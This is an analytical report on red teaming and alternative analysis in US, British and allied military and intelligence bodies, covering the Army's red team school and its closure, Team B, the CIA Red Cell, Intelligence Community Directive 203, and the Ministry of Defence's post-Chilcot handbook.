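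Oren illustrates the technique with Operation Fortitude, the deception before the Normandy landings in 1944. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton and used false radio traffic and visual displays to make it appear to be opposite the Pas-de-Calais. The deception kept German forces waiting there even after the landings had begun. The planners succeeded because they understood what the Germans believed about them. The example explains the technique well but is not evidence for the course, which began sixty years later. Experiments on other techniques of this kind have given mixed results.

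### Where the graduates worked

The school's brochure described red teams as part of a commander's "special staff", the Army's category for specialists outside the main staff sections. Their duties were to challenge planning assumptions, do independent analysis, examine courses of action and identify vulnerabilities. According to handbook text reproduced by OODA Loop, a security news site, red teams worked in the Army and Navy staffs in Washington, in Army headquarters down to the brigade, a unit of a few thousand soldiers, and in the combatant commands. Each combatant command directs American forces from all services, either in a region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or for a particular function.

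In the combatant commands, though, the red teams sat inside the joint intelligence operations centres. Each team belonged to an organisation whose assessments it was supposed to question, and had to go through that organisation's chief to reach the planners. The school was in a similar position because it belonged to the intelligence branch of the Army's training command.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised against this arrangement in Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, a non-binding document issued in May 2016. The note, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommends that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff. Even when both study the same problem, different people should approve their papers. Joint Publication 5-0, the American manual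 for joint planning, later encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, according to Gerber. It did not oblige commanders to act on the teams' findings.

Practice has since moved away from the 2016 advice. Oren wrote in 2026 that red teams were mostly in intelligence sections, staffed by intelligence officers, civilians and sergeants who typically had no red team training. Under a 2022 joint intelligence guide, red teams are to support the intelligence staff's study of the operating environment and the adversary's perspective, though they are also to encourage critical thought. Armed Forces Journal warned of roughly this outcome in 2012.

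The services differed in how much they wrote about red teams. The Navy Warfare Development Command issued the *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook* in 2011. Oren counted 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps planning manual and 10 in the Army's, which has more than 400 pages. The Air Force's operations manual has two paragraphs on red teams, in which they play the enemy. Such counts are a poor guide to what headquarters do, since the Marines wrote the most about red teams but were the first to close their school for them.

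### What the command red teams achieved

Most of the evidence comes from people who served on red teams or trained for them. Gerber's account of Central Command is the most useful because it includes which assumptions the red team challenged. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the NATO-led mission ended, and that the Syrian civil war would soon bring down President Bashar Assad. The red team argued that the Afghan forces might not be able to do this and that Assad could last longer than expected.

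The planners accepted that both alternatives were possible but did very little with them. They had no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, no incentive to complicate an already difficult task, and no rule requiring them to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. In this account, the team had access to the plans and enough independence to criticise them, but it had no influence beyond the planners.

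Assad held on until December 2024, so the team was right that his fall was not near. The Afghan case is less clear. After the NATO-led mission ended in December 2014, the Afghan forces kept the Taliban out of Kabul for more than six years with American money and air power, then collapsed in August 2021. A planner could fairly argue that the assumption held for longer than most plans last. The team could reply that the forces had never shown they could fight without American help, which was what mattered. Both predictions are also too vague to score, because the team said only that the forces "might" fail and that Assad "could" endure.

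Gerber tells the story more than a decade later and chose these two cases to support an argument, so the account omits any false alarms. The planners might also remember the team's papers as too vague to plan from. Even so, the explanation for the team's failure is believable because it identifies a gap in procedure, without flattering the team or blaming anyone's stupidity. Others could check it against the command's planning rules in force in 2013.

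The Marine Corps built up its own red teams under General James Amos, its commandant from 2010 to 2014. Micah Zenko interviewed red team members and the people around them for his 2015 book, and found that command staffs often resisted the Marine teams and that a team could do little without its commander's support. Interviews are good evidence of how colleagues treated a red team but weaker evidence of whether it improved a plan, because the plans are secret and the people most willing to talk about red teams usually believe in them.

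Enthusiasts make larger claims. Hoffman credits red teams with improving decisions including President Bush's to send more troops to Iraq in 2007, but does not explain what the teams changed. Oren relays a retired general's view that "red-team analysis" helped the 7th Infantry Division in the 1989 invasion of Panama. The invasion came fifteen years before the school existed, so the general was applying a later term to good intelligence work.

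The school itself made more modest claims for red teaming. TRADOC G2, the intelligence staff of the Army's training command, called it "diagnostic, preventative, and corrective" but said it was neither predictive nor a solution. That modesty is sensible, but it left the school with no result to show an official looking for savings.

### The closure

In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would stop funding it on 1 October 2021 and use its $2.5 million "for other priorities". French added that the Army and the rest of the Department of Defense would then be unable to train red teamers, and that the school's leaders had no remaining way to get the decision reconsidered. The school closed in 2021, and the Army named no successor.

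French did not say in the statement what the other priorities were. Coffee or Die Magazine reported the decision alongside the Army's moves in the same months to close its Asymmetric Warfare Group and its Rapid Equipping Force, which had both helped troops adapt to insurgents. The Army said it needed the people and money to prepare for Russia and China. That shift is probably the best explanation for the school's closure, since the school had also grown out of the Iraq war and had "cultural studies" in its name. Hoffman blamed the diversion of Pentagon money to a wall on the Mexican border and President Trump's dislike of contrary analysis. But he quoted no official who gave either reason, and by his own account the Marines had closed their red team school at Quantico, Virginia, a couple of years earlier.

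Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer and Pentagon official, called the decision shortsighted. He accepted the turn towards major powers but thought small wars were still far more likely. He compared the cuts with the years after Vietnam, when the Army persuaded itself that it would never fight another counterinsurgency. His argument is sound but limited, because it defends the school as a source of expertise on small wars. A better defence would have started with the need to test assumptions in any planning, including planning for a war with China.

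The school closed despite high-level praise. Its website displayed a statement by General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, that every assumption the Army holds must be challenged. Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officer, when the school closed, but the Army controlled its budget.

In *On Red Team's Closure*, an anonymous graduate, logos52, calls the closure "100% justified". The writer still values the lessons but says the tools took too much time, needed too many trained facilitators, and made leaders hesitate over unforeseen events. Logos52 would have kept about a fifth of the programme, mainly the critical thinking, as short drills. They would have replaced much of the self-reflection strand with a 30-minute journal exercise, and cultural empathy with training in how to adopt an opponent's viewpoint and then return to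 one's own aims.

logos52 also argues that AI can now produce dozens of criticisms in minutes, so that the scarce skill is judging which ones matter. This cannot have justified a decision made in 2020, two years before such tools were in general use. It also points towards more training, because a staff that receives fifty objections from a machine needs somebody who has practised telling a serious one from a trivial one.

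The two graduates largely agree about how demanding the programme was. Hoffman admits that the Army's courses were too much for some commands to absorb, and his company sells a faster version. Neither cites a comparison between plans that a trained red team had examined and plans that it had not. The school had seventeen years to arrange one and, as far as the public record shows, never did. Without it, the Army could not know whether it was saving $2.5 million or losing something worth far more. The amount was small by the Army's standards. In the same month, the Pentagon awarded Texas A&M University up to $20 million a year to run a consortium on hypersonic weapons.

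### What remains in 2026

The Army kept red team positions after its school closed. When Oren searched the Army's personnel system in September 2024, it listed 235 positions for people with red team training across the regular Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. That figure counts positions rather than trained people, and without the school, each retirement makes the positions harder to fill. Oren found very little formal red team instruction left in the armed forces, apart from courses for certain cyber operations and within Special Operations Command. Gerber describes the remaining instruction as scattered across service schools and online modules. Private companies have taken over some of the training, and Hoffman says his company has trained staff at Army Futures Command and Strategic Command.

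It is harder to establish how many combatant commands still have a team that examines the command's own reasoning. Neither Gerber nor Oren lists the commands that do. The Navy is building a "Navy Red Enterprise" to expand its red teaming, but naval intelligence runs the project, so it may focus mainly on understanding enemies.

The Office of Net Assessment, a better-known source of contrary analysis in the Pentagon, has also shrunk. Founded in 1973, it compared American military strength with that of rivals and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. It often contradicted accepted views, but it was not a red team because it did not review current plans. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it closed. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’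 Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), the order reassigned the staff, cancelled the contracts and gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office to suit Hegseth's priorities.

Senator Chuck Grassley had written to Hegseth a month earlier, accusing the office of wasting money and asking for a record of the net assessments it had produced since 2007. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, objected that closing it would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and raise the risk of miscalculation over China. Hegseth restored the office that October with a lower status and a smaller budget. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) still listed the office and its director's post as disestablished in July 2026, perhaps because the new head ranks too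 low to appear. The office's influence often depended on the defence secretary's priorities and relationship with its director, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported, and Donald Rumsfeld had relied on it heavily in the early 2000s.

### Gerber's proposals

In January 2026 Gerber made four proposals for reviving red teaming without simply reopening the school.

**Training all planners** would mean teaching every new planner about biases, blind spots and untested assumptions, perhaps in a two-hour module, and teaching senior planners more. This would take few resources and give planners and critics a common vocabulary. But two hours is far less than the old 18 weeks. And at Central Command in 2013, planners understood the red team's objections but had no way to incorporate them, so ignorance was not the problem there.

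The type of red team would depend on the command. Headquarters that constantly revise plans for large wars, such as European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, would have permanent red teams. Africa Command and Space Command, which plan less often or on narrower subjects, might need only outside reviewers at major exercises and updates, though those reviewers would also need training. Gerber wants the commands or the department to study which arrangement works before spending money, which would supply the evidence the school never produced. Assumptions can become outdated unnoticed in a plan that nobody has opened for three years, so a command that plans rarely may need its reviewers more urgently when they do come.

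Oren wants the Army to reopen a school and put trained people further down the hierarchy, in divisions, brigades and battalions, mostly as an extra duty. They would help write plans as well as question them, which would improve their access because they would be involved from the start. But they would be less independent, because an officer who helped design a course of action is badly placed to criticize it later, especially when the commander whose plan it is also writes that officer's performance report.

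Staffs revise major plans repeatedly, and Gerber recommends that they check and update a list of core assumptions each time. Planners who review assumptions one at a time, and find each of them reasonable, can easily miss how likely it is that at least one is false. For example, if a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. If the chance for one of them falls to 60%, the chance for all five drops to 39%. Real assumptions often fail together, which makes the exact figures unreliable but gives a staff another reason to examine the list as a whole.

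Staff could still treat an audit as a last-minute formality. Gerber would therefore make it compulsory to hear the red team and to give written reasons for rejecting its findings. A 2015 directive already calls for American intelligence analysts to give such reasons. Of Gerber's proposals, this one comes closest to fixing what went wrong in 2013. It would have shown the commander the doubts about the Afghan forces, along with a named planner's reasons for dismissing them. The commander might well have dismissed them too, but later staffs could have used the record to reconsider the decision.

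Forecasters would keep estimating the chance that an important assumption still holds, and a sharp fall in that estimate would trigger a review between scheduled updates. Suppose a plan assumes that a government will survive the year, and the staff agrees to reopen the plan if the estimate falls below 70%. A drop from 85% to 65% would then trigger a review without requiring a subordinate to tell a general that the plan looks doubtful. The staff would need to choose the threshold carefully, because a high one produces constant reviews and a low one may trigger a review only after the crisis is public.

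Gerber, who works at RAND, suggests the RAND Forecasting Initiative as one source of estimates, but other forecasters could do the job. A bigger limitation is that forecasters can only track assumptions that somebody has written down specifically enough to be proved true or false. "Partner forces will remain capable" would have to become something like "the army will still hold these six provincial capitals on 1 June". The method also misses beliefs so widely shared that nobody thinks to list them, so a staff would still need someone whose job is to look for them.

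## The CIA Red Cell and required alternative analysis in US intelligence

After American intelligence chiefs let the idea of a devil's advocate office lapse in 1975, the agencies tried an outside panel, then a small office at the CIA, and eventually written rules for every analyst.

### Team B, 1976

The outside panel grew out of a dispute over Soviet nuclear forces. The agencies regularly gave the president a joint judgement, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on the Soviet Union's long-range weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought these estimates too low. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Gerald Ford to have other people analyse the same evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to read the next estimate first. The board found it weak and repeated the request in April 1976,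 and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how three panels of outsiders, the B Teams, received the same data as the official estimators, the A Team. Two of the panels examined air defence and missile accuracy, and the committee found their exchanges with the agencies the most rewarding part of the exercise. The third, which people now call Team B, studied Soviet objectives.

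Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose Team B's members, so people who already believed the estimates were too low helped pick the critics. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the team. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists William Van Cleave, Seymour Weiss, Paul Wolfowitz and the generals John Vogt and Daniel Graham among those present. In 1974 Graham had proposed that the agencies attach a devil's advocate's dissent to some estimates and label it as artificial, whereas Team B's members believed their own dissent.

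Team B argued that the estimators had projected American ideas onto Moscow. American doctrine rested on mutual assured destruction, which holds that neither side can win a nuclear war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Soviet leaders, in Team B's view, saw nuclear war as a war like any other and had built their forces to fight, survive and win one. Team B said the estimators had missed this partly because they studied each weapons programme in isolation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints extracts from the report, maintains that American analysts still make some of these mistakes.

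Later evidence contradicts Team B's central claim. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a release from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, summarises a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. They reported that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and wanted to avoid one in all circumstances. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study had found that Moscow could not win even if it struck first. Former officials have reason to present themselves as prudent, and a general staff may plan to win a war that its leaders mean to avoid. The 1968 study is harder to dismiss, because it predates Team B by eight years. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded after most of the records were released that virtually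 all of the team's criticisms had been wrong.

The board still had grounds for its original complaint. Senator Malcolm Wallop recalled that the estimates first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American number of missiles, and then that it would not exceed that number by much. Both predictions were wrong. The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the team's charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that analysts put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought.

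### Why Team B became a warning

The Senate committee approved of asking outsiders to review estimates, but found that the team's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. It did not try to decide who was right about Soviet forces. The team had also spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write an alternative to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

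Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate gloomier. He pointed out that the armed services and the State Department already helped draft estimates and often used their right to dissent. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that anyone testing an official view would naturally choose people who doubted it. He wrote that a similar panel in 1962 would have consisted of people who doubted the "missile gap", the earlier, mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was more accurate.

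Moynihan had a point, and it shows a problem with relying on authentic dissent. In Nemeth's experiments, authentic dissenters were more effective than assigned critics. But an organisation that wants such people has to select them for their opinions, so whoever selects them can decide the result in advance. Bush could have reduced this problem by also appointing a panel that thought the estimates too alarming. Readers would have seen how far each group could stretch the same evidence, and neither could have presented itself as the only alternative.

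Team B had full access to the data, but it gained much of its influence outside the agencies. Details of its work reached the press in December 1976, against the orders of Bush and the board's chairman. The committee rejected a newspaper's account that the team had reversed the official estimate. But a year later, Moynihan observed that the team's view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington.

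Marchio recounts that in 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction wanted a formal system of contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". The commission insisted that these groups avoid what it considered the flaw in Team B, always taking a harder line.

### Small experiments before 2001

In the meantime, the agencies set up several less prominent bodies. In 1977 the CIA gave a Senior Review Panel the task of criticising important drafts and acting as devil's advocate. Its original members were an ambassador, a retired general and an academic. In 1982 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, asked about using devil's advocates more systematically. The panel advised trying it on one or two subjects first and having the analysts who handled the daily reporting do the work, whereas Shryock had wanted a critic who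 did not read all of that reporting. A separate Strategic Warning Staff also challenged accepted views, and a 1978 paper defended it as "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor. The agencies abolished their formal warning structure in 2011.

None of this made alternative analysis routine. The blog Isegoria reproduces a magazine account of the Red Cell that cites a 2005 review by the CIA's inspector general. The reviewers found that one group of counterterrorism analysts had produced a single piece of alternative analysis before the 11 September 2001 attacks. The analysts said they "did not have the luxury" of doing more.

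### How the Red Cell began

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, summoned his chief of staff and Jami Miscik, a leader of the CIA's analysts. Tenet wanted a group that would tell him things others didn't and make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts formed the group the next morning. Tenet chose the name "Red Cell" because it sounded alluring and conspiratorial.

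The first members included junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer, who ran agents. By design, none was an expert on terrorism and only one specialised in the Middle East. Miscik wanted creative people who would combine existing reports in different ways, which resembled Shryock's idea of a critic with a fresh perspective. Although the members came from different jobs, Carmen Medina, a senior analyst, thought the early team was "way too masculine and way too white" and believed it missed perspectives from the developing world.

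Paul Frandano, who co-directed the Red Cell for its first four years, said Tenet had told it to anger senior analysts, and that it was failing if it didn't. Some were angry that non-experts were questioning their work, and others later admitted to envying the Red Cell's freedom. A unit with such instructions needs a powerful protector, and the heading on its memos, "DCI Red Cell", showed readers that it had the protection of Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI).

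The Red Cell outlasted its founder, Tenet, who resigned in 2004. It was still writing memos in early 2010, and two from that period later became public. Its survival under several directors suggests that it had become an ordinary part of the CIA, though a director can easily keep such a unit open without reading its memos.

### Three pages at a time

The Red Cell wrote memos of about three pages, compared with the 56 pages of Team B's report. In one, "The View from Usama's Cave", analysts imagined what Osama bin Laden might be thinking. A Red Cell report dated 13 March 2003 is numbered 107. If the numbering began at one, the group had issued about six numbered reports a month since its creation, in addition to a separate series of special memoranda.

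The special memorandum published as the CIA's *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (2003) shows how the group worked. It appeared on 22 January 2003, two months before the American invasion of Iraq. A note on the first page told readers that the Red Cell's work was "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". The writers then asked what Saddam Hussein might do once he saw that an invasion was coming, and arranged his options by how desperate he was:

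- He might cooperate a little more. He could "discover" some hidden weapons, execute a plausible culprit and keep the rest, or pretend to retire in favour of a council he had picked himself.
- He might create a crisis. He could hide agents among the 17,000 Iraqis expected at the February pilgrimage to Mecca and start anti-American riots, put schoolchildren on likely bombing targets, or announce that he had a nuclear weapon.
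- He might attack first. He could fire missiles at Israel and make them appear to come from Syria, in the hope of starting an Arab-Israeli war.

The memo is vivid and easy to read, and it could have helped a commander or diplomat think of precautions. But it gives no probabilities, beyond suggesting that Saddam would prefer options that did not require him to trust anyone, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

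The bigger weakness is that the Red Cell, though it thought unconventionally about Saddam's choices, assumed like the rest of American intelligence that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that Saddam had a "limited but real capability" to deliver them by missile and aircraft. Investigators later found no such stockpiles. The Red Cell's mandate covered "the full range of relevant analytic issues", so it was free to argue that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, and it may have done so in a memo that remains secret. Judging by their titles, the CIA's *If Saddam Escapes His Box* (2003) and the other memos released from those weeks are also about what Saddam might do next.

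Under the Israeli officers' scheme, the January memo counts as alternative thinking rather than devil's advocacy, so it could leave a false official judgement unchallenged. A service with an office like the Red Cell still needs someone to argue directly against the service's main conclusions.

### Readers and influence

Senior officials knew about the Red Cell. Richard Haass, who then headed the State Department's policy planning staff, recalled years later in a Council on Foreign Relations conversation that its analysts dreamed up ways for enemies to cause major problems. Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, said such writing attracts policymakers partly because they know the world is complicated and mistrust anyone who offers a single outcome.

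Decisions that changed because of a Red Cell memo are much harder to find. Philip Mudd, a senior manager of counterterrorism analysis at the time, did not object to the memos but would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The question was fair, because a memo that lists a dozen possible plots without indicating which is most likely gives an official with limited staff no way to choose among them.

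The two memos from 2010 differ in how directly they questioned policy. One, which WikiLeaks published that August, considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared it to a Washington think tank's musings and found nothing new in it. The other, cited by title in the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes, warned against relying on public apathy to keep West European troops in Afghanistan. It challenged an assumption on which the NATO mission depended, so it was closer to the work of Central Command's red team.

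The Red Cell's admirers have mostly vouched for its value without showing what it changed. Marchio writes of its "success" but names no assessment that analysts revised because of it. The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), co-written by former Red Cell co-chief Robert Ovelmen, draws lessons from the unit for the 25th anniversary of the attacks and argues that the United States can no longer "sit back and wait to be surprised". Ovelmen won the CIA's highest award for analysis in 2004, so the agency's leaders evidently valued his work, but the award does not show that policymakers acted on it. Better evidence would be an estimate that analysts rewrote after reading a Red Cell memo, or a record of precautions that an official ordered because of it.

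### Alternative analysis as a legal duty

In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It made the director responsible for alternative analysis of the information and conclusions in intelligence products, which the act also calls "red team analysis". According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI, the act requires it to put a particular person or body in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and properly reasoned. The act did not require a permanent office to carry out alternative analysis.

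ODNI turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all the agencies' analysis. The first version, from 2007, called for alternative analysis "where appropriate" and structured analytic techniques "to the extent possible". Those qualifiers made it easy for busy analysts to skip both, and experiments on the techniques have had mixed results.

The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which later amendments have changed only slightly, for instance by requiring annual training. It contains nine standards of analytic method. Three of them do much of the work of a critic:

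- **Assumptions.** Analysts must say which of their statements are assumptions when an argument hangs on them, and explain what would follow if they were wrong.
- **Alternatives.** Analysts should identify and assess plausible alternatives, especially when they are very uncertain or when an unlikely event would do great harm. General Wilson had suggested similar criteria for appointing a devil's advocate in 1975.
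- **Uncertainty.** Analysts must express how likely they think an event is, using a fixed scale. "Unlikely", for example, means a chance of 20–45%, and "very unlikely" 5–20%.

The invented assessment used earlier, "Country A will not close the strait this summer, because its own oil leaves through it", would fail on all three. An analyst who followed the directive might write:

> Country A is very unlikely to close the strait this summer. We assume its government cannot do without oil revenue for more than a few weeks. If it has stored enough oil abroad, closure becomes more likely. Alternatively, a single mine could close the strait without any decision by Country A, if it led insurers to withdraw cover. We think this is less likely because insurers kept covering ships after two similar incidents. New mine-laying or a sudden rise in oil stored abroad would change our view.

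A reader can now see where to challenge the judgement. For example, someone who knows how much oil Country A has stored could overturn it without being an expert on the country's leaders. Gerber wants military planners to follow a similar rule. The format still depends on the analyst's honesty and imagination, because an analyst who wants to protect the main judgement can list a weak alternative and refute it.

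### Does anyone check?

ODNI evaluators grade finished products against the directive. Marchio used to be one. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, notes that even the document describing the rating scale does not appear to be public, and that it is unclear whether two evaluators would give the same product the same grade, whether products with high grades are better, and how to combine the separate grades into one. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how often analysts state their assumptions or whether the practice has improved since 2007.

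A useful measure would include a separate score for the standard on alternatives, since good sourcing and clear prose could otherwise hide weak work on it. It would also record whether the alternatives were serious. One test would be to check how often, in a sample of predictions, the outcome matched an alternative that the analysts had listed. If the outcome was often missing from the product altogether, the analysts were complying with the form of the rule but not its purpose.

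ODNI's *Objectivity*, a page found on the office's archive site in July 2026, describes the standards and an ombudsman for analysis, but an archived page is weak evidence that anyone enforces the rules. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, raised doubts about how well the rules protect people when she dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy, Maria Langan Riekhof, who later co-wrote the article on the Red Cell's lessons. Gabbard's office accused them of politicising intelligence. Critics noted that the council had just contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Whichever account is right, the directive requires analysis to be independent of political considerations but does not prevent a director from removing the people in charge of it.

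### The bin Laden compound

In the search for Osama bin Laden, the US president received several separate judgements. By early 2011 the CIA had traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence that bin Laden lived there was circumstantial, and nobody had identified him in a photograph.

President Barack Obama received widely differing estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The CIA's lead analyst on the case put it at about 95%, and several colleagues said about 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. He considered the evidence weaker than the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons, which had turned out to be wrong. Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had asked people new to the case to review it, and their lowest estimate was 40%.

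Morell told Obama that the officials had all seen the same intelligence. Those who had spent years successfully tracking al-Qaeda were confident, and those who had lived through the Iraq failure were cautious. Their estimates therefore differed mostly because some trusted this kind of evidence more than others did, which a single agreed figure would have hidden.

Obama told the meeting that the odds were 50–50 and later complained that such probabilities disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. Treating the estimates as a coin toss discarded information, although he was right that they were not precise measurements. The four estimates above average 69%, but averaging helps less when everyone relies on the same evidence, as they did here.

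The difference between Obama's 50% and the average of 69% mattered only if the minimum chance that justified a raid lay between them. If the minimum was 60%, for example, the average supported a raid and Obama's figure did not. If it was 35%, every adviser's estimate supported a raid and further argument about the number was pointless. Leiter made roughly this argument, telling Obama that even 40% was far better than anything the agencies had had in ten years. Obama ordered the raid, and American commandos killed bin Laden in the compound on 2 May 2011.

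The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes list the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the bin Laden raid as an example of successful red teaming. The result alone can't support that description, because the outside reviewers lowered the estimate that bin Laden was there, and he was. It also doesn't prove them wrong, since events with a 40% chance happen often. If the lead analyst, who put the chance at 95%, and the most doubtful reviewer, who put it at 40%, had seemed equally reliable beforehand, the outcome favours the analyst by only a little over two to one. The critics were useful because they gave the president a serious case against the official view while he could still act on it, and because he knew how much they disagreed.

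### A director's favour or a written duty

The office and the rule fail in different ways.

| | Independence | Access | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | Free of the agencies, but its sponsors chose members who shared their view | The same data as the official estimators | Strong in public debate, limited in the estimate itself |
| Red Cell | Chose unconventional subjects under the director's protection | Existing intelligence reports | Known to senior officials, but with no public record of changed decisions |
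| Directive 203 | Analysts criticise their own work, and ODNI evaluators grade it | Whatever the analysts themselves can see | Analysts must address alternatives, but readers need not respond |

An office like the Red Cell needs a patron above all. Zenko's first rule for red teams is that "The Boss Must Buy In", and Tenet's support explains how a few non-experts could irritate the CIA's senior analysts and keep their jobs. A written requirement for alternative analysis doesn't depend on one person's enthusiasm, and it applies to routine papers that no small office would have time to read. It might also have helped in 2002 by forcing Iraq analysts to state their assumption that Saddam had kept his weapons, though people rarely list assumptions they don't notice, and those analysts may have regarded the weapons as a fact.

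The Red Cell was better placed to notice such a belief but had no power to make anyone answer. The directive requires analysts to consider alternatives but lets them choose which. ODNI could combine the two by requiring analysts to respond, in each estimate, to any Red Cell memo on the same subject. This would add perhaps a page to the estimate and make Mudd's question easier to answer, since every memo would at least require a reply. The Red Cell would then have reason to write fewer and more specific memos, because the replies would expose its weak ones.

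## Red teaming in Britain, the Netherlands and NATO

### What the Iraq inquiries found

British intelligence was also wrong about Iraq's weapons, and two official inquiries examined why. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in 2004 that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified. He also found signs that analysts had overreacted to having underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War by favouring worst-case estimates.

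Sir John Chilcot's much longer inquiry covered the whole war and reported in 2016. It found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's national assessments, nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons. Apparently nobody in London had the job of putting the unpopular view to leaders, whereas in Israel in 2023 a critic at least did so.

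The Ministry of Defence responded with the "Chilcot checklist", a list of questions for planners, and with advice on "reasonable challenge", the idea that staff should question doubtful reasoning and their superiors should welcome the questions. In the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022), two ministry officials described the results to peers. John Ridge, the director of defence innovation, had used the checklist when planning operations and said senior leaders now objected openly when someone in a meeting dismissed a challenge. Rob Johnson, who ran the ministry's challenge office, said he saw a reminder on his work laptop every morning to challenge others constructively.

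Ridge's account is the better evidence because it describes behaviour, but both men were speaking in public for their employer. The advice also has limited reach, because the prime minister made the decisions that Chilcot criticised most, and planners who use a checklist rarely meet the prime minister.

### From red teams to a "red team mindset"

The UK Ministry of Defence first published guidance on red teaming in February 2010 and issued new editions in January 2013 and June 2021. The first two editions focused on setting up independent red teams to help with decisions. According to the Ministry of Defence's *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), the third edition is mainly for individuals and working teams who want to criticise their own ideas, and formal teams are no longer its central theme.

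The UK Ministry of Defence argued that formal teams were costly and might be too slow for modern events. That is true of some decisions, but the British government had about a year to consider invading Iraq. The ministry nevertheless used Chilcot's findings to justify the new edition, arguing that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis. It probably could have, but the case supports the older approach of using formal teams better than the new one. Almost everyone involved believed that Iraq had the weapons, so an outsider was more likely than the staff to question that belief.

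The quick habits in the handbook are meant to counter ten common errors. To stop a senior officer from steering the discussion, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the seniors speak last. To correct overconfidence, one team member argues that the plan will fail and explains why. The ministry suggests rotating this role and giving it to someone who did little of the planning. Rotation makes it harder for colleagues to dismiss one person as a contrarian, but it also means nobody holds the role long enough to get good at it.

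Another habit, the "outside-in view", is meant to correct planners who look only at their own forces. They summarise the plan, list outside influences under six headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), and pick out the serious ones. The ministry illustrates the error with the airborne landing at Arnhem in 1944. The division's commander, Roy Urquhart, later admitted that the planners had thought too little about how a built-up area would hamper movement. They had also underestimated how fast the Germans would react and missed the value of a nearby ferry. The method only partly fits this example, because none of the six headings is reserved for the enemy.

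The fuller techniques can take several hours, and the ministry prefers a separate team to carry them out. In a "quality of information check", reviewers go back to the sources behind a plan. They ask whether the planners quoted the sources faithfully, whether the sources are all of one type, and whether the evidence is enough to support the conclusion. In an "assumptions review", they write out the plan or estimate, mark its stated and unstated assumptions, and question each one.

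The table applies some of the ministry's questions to the belief that Iraq still had chemical weapons. The answers are illustrative and benefit from hindsight, though a reviewer in 2002 could have written most of them.

| Question | Possible answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| What evidence supports the assumption? | Iraq's past use of such weapons, its obstruction of inspectors, and a few recent human sources |
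| Could it have been true in the past but not now? | Yes. Inspectors destroyed large stocks after 1991 |
| Under what circumstances might it be invalid? | Iraq may have destroyed the rest and kept quiet about it, so as not to look weak to Iran |
| What is the impact if it is invalid? | The main public reason for the war disappears |
| Rating: supported, caveated or unsupported? | Caveated |

The ministry tells reviewers to find unstated assumptions by looking for words such as "typically", "generally" or "experience has shown". A writer who regards an assumption as a fact will not use these words, so the search will miss it.

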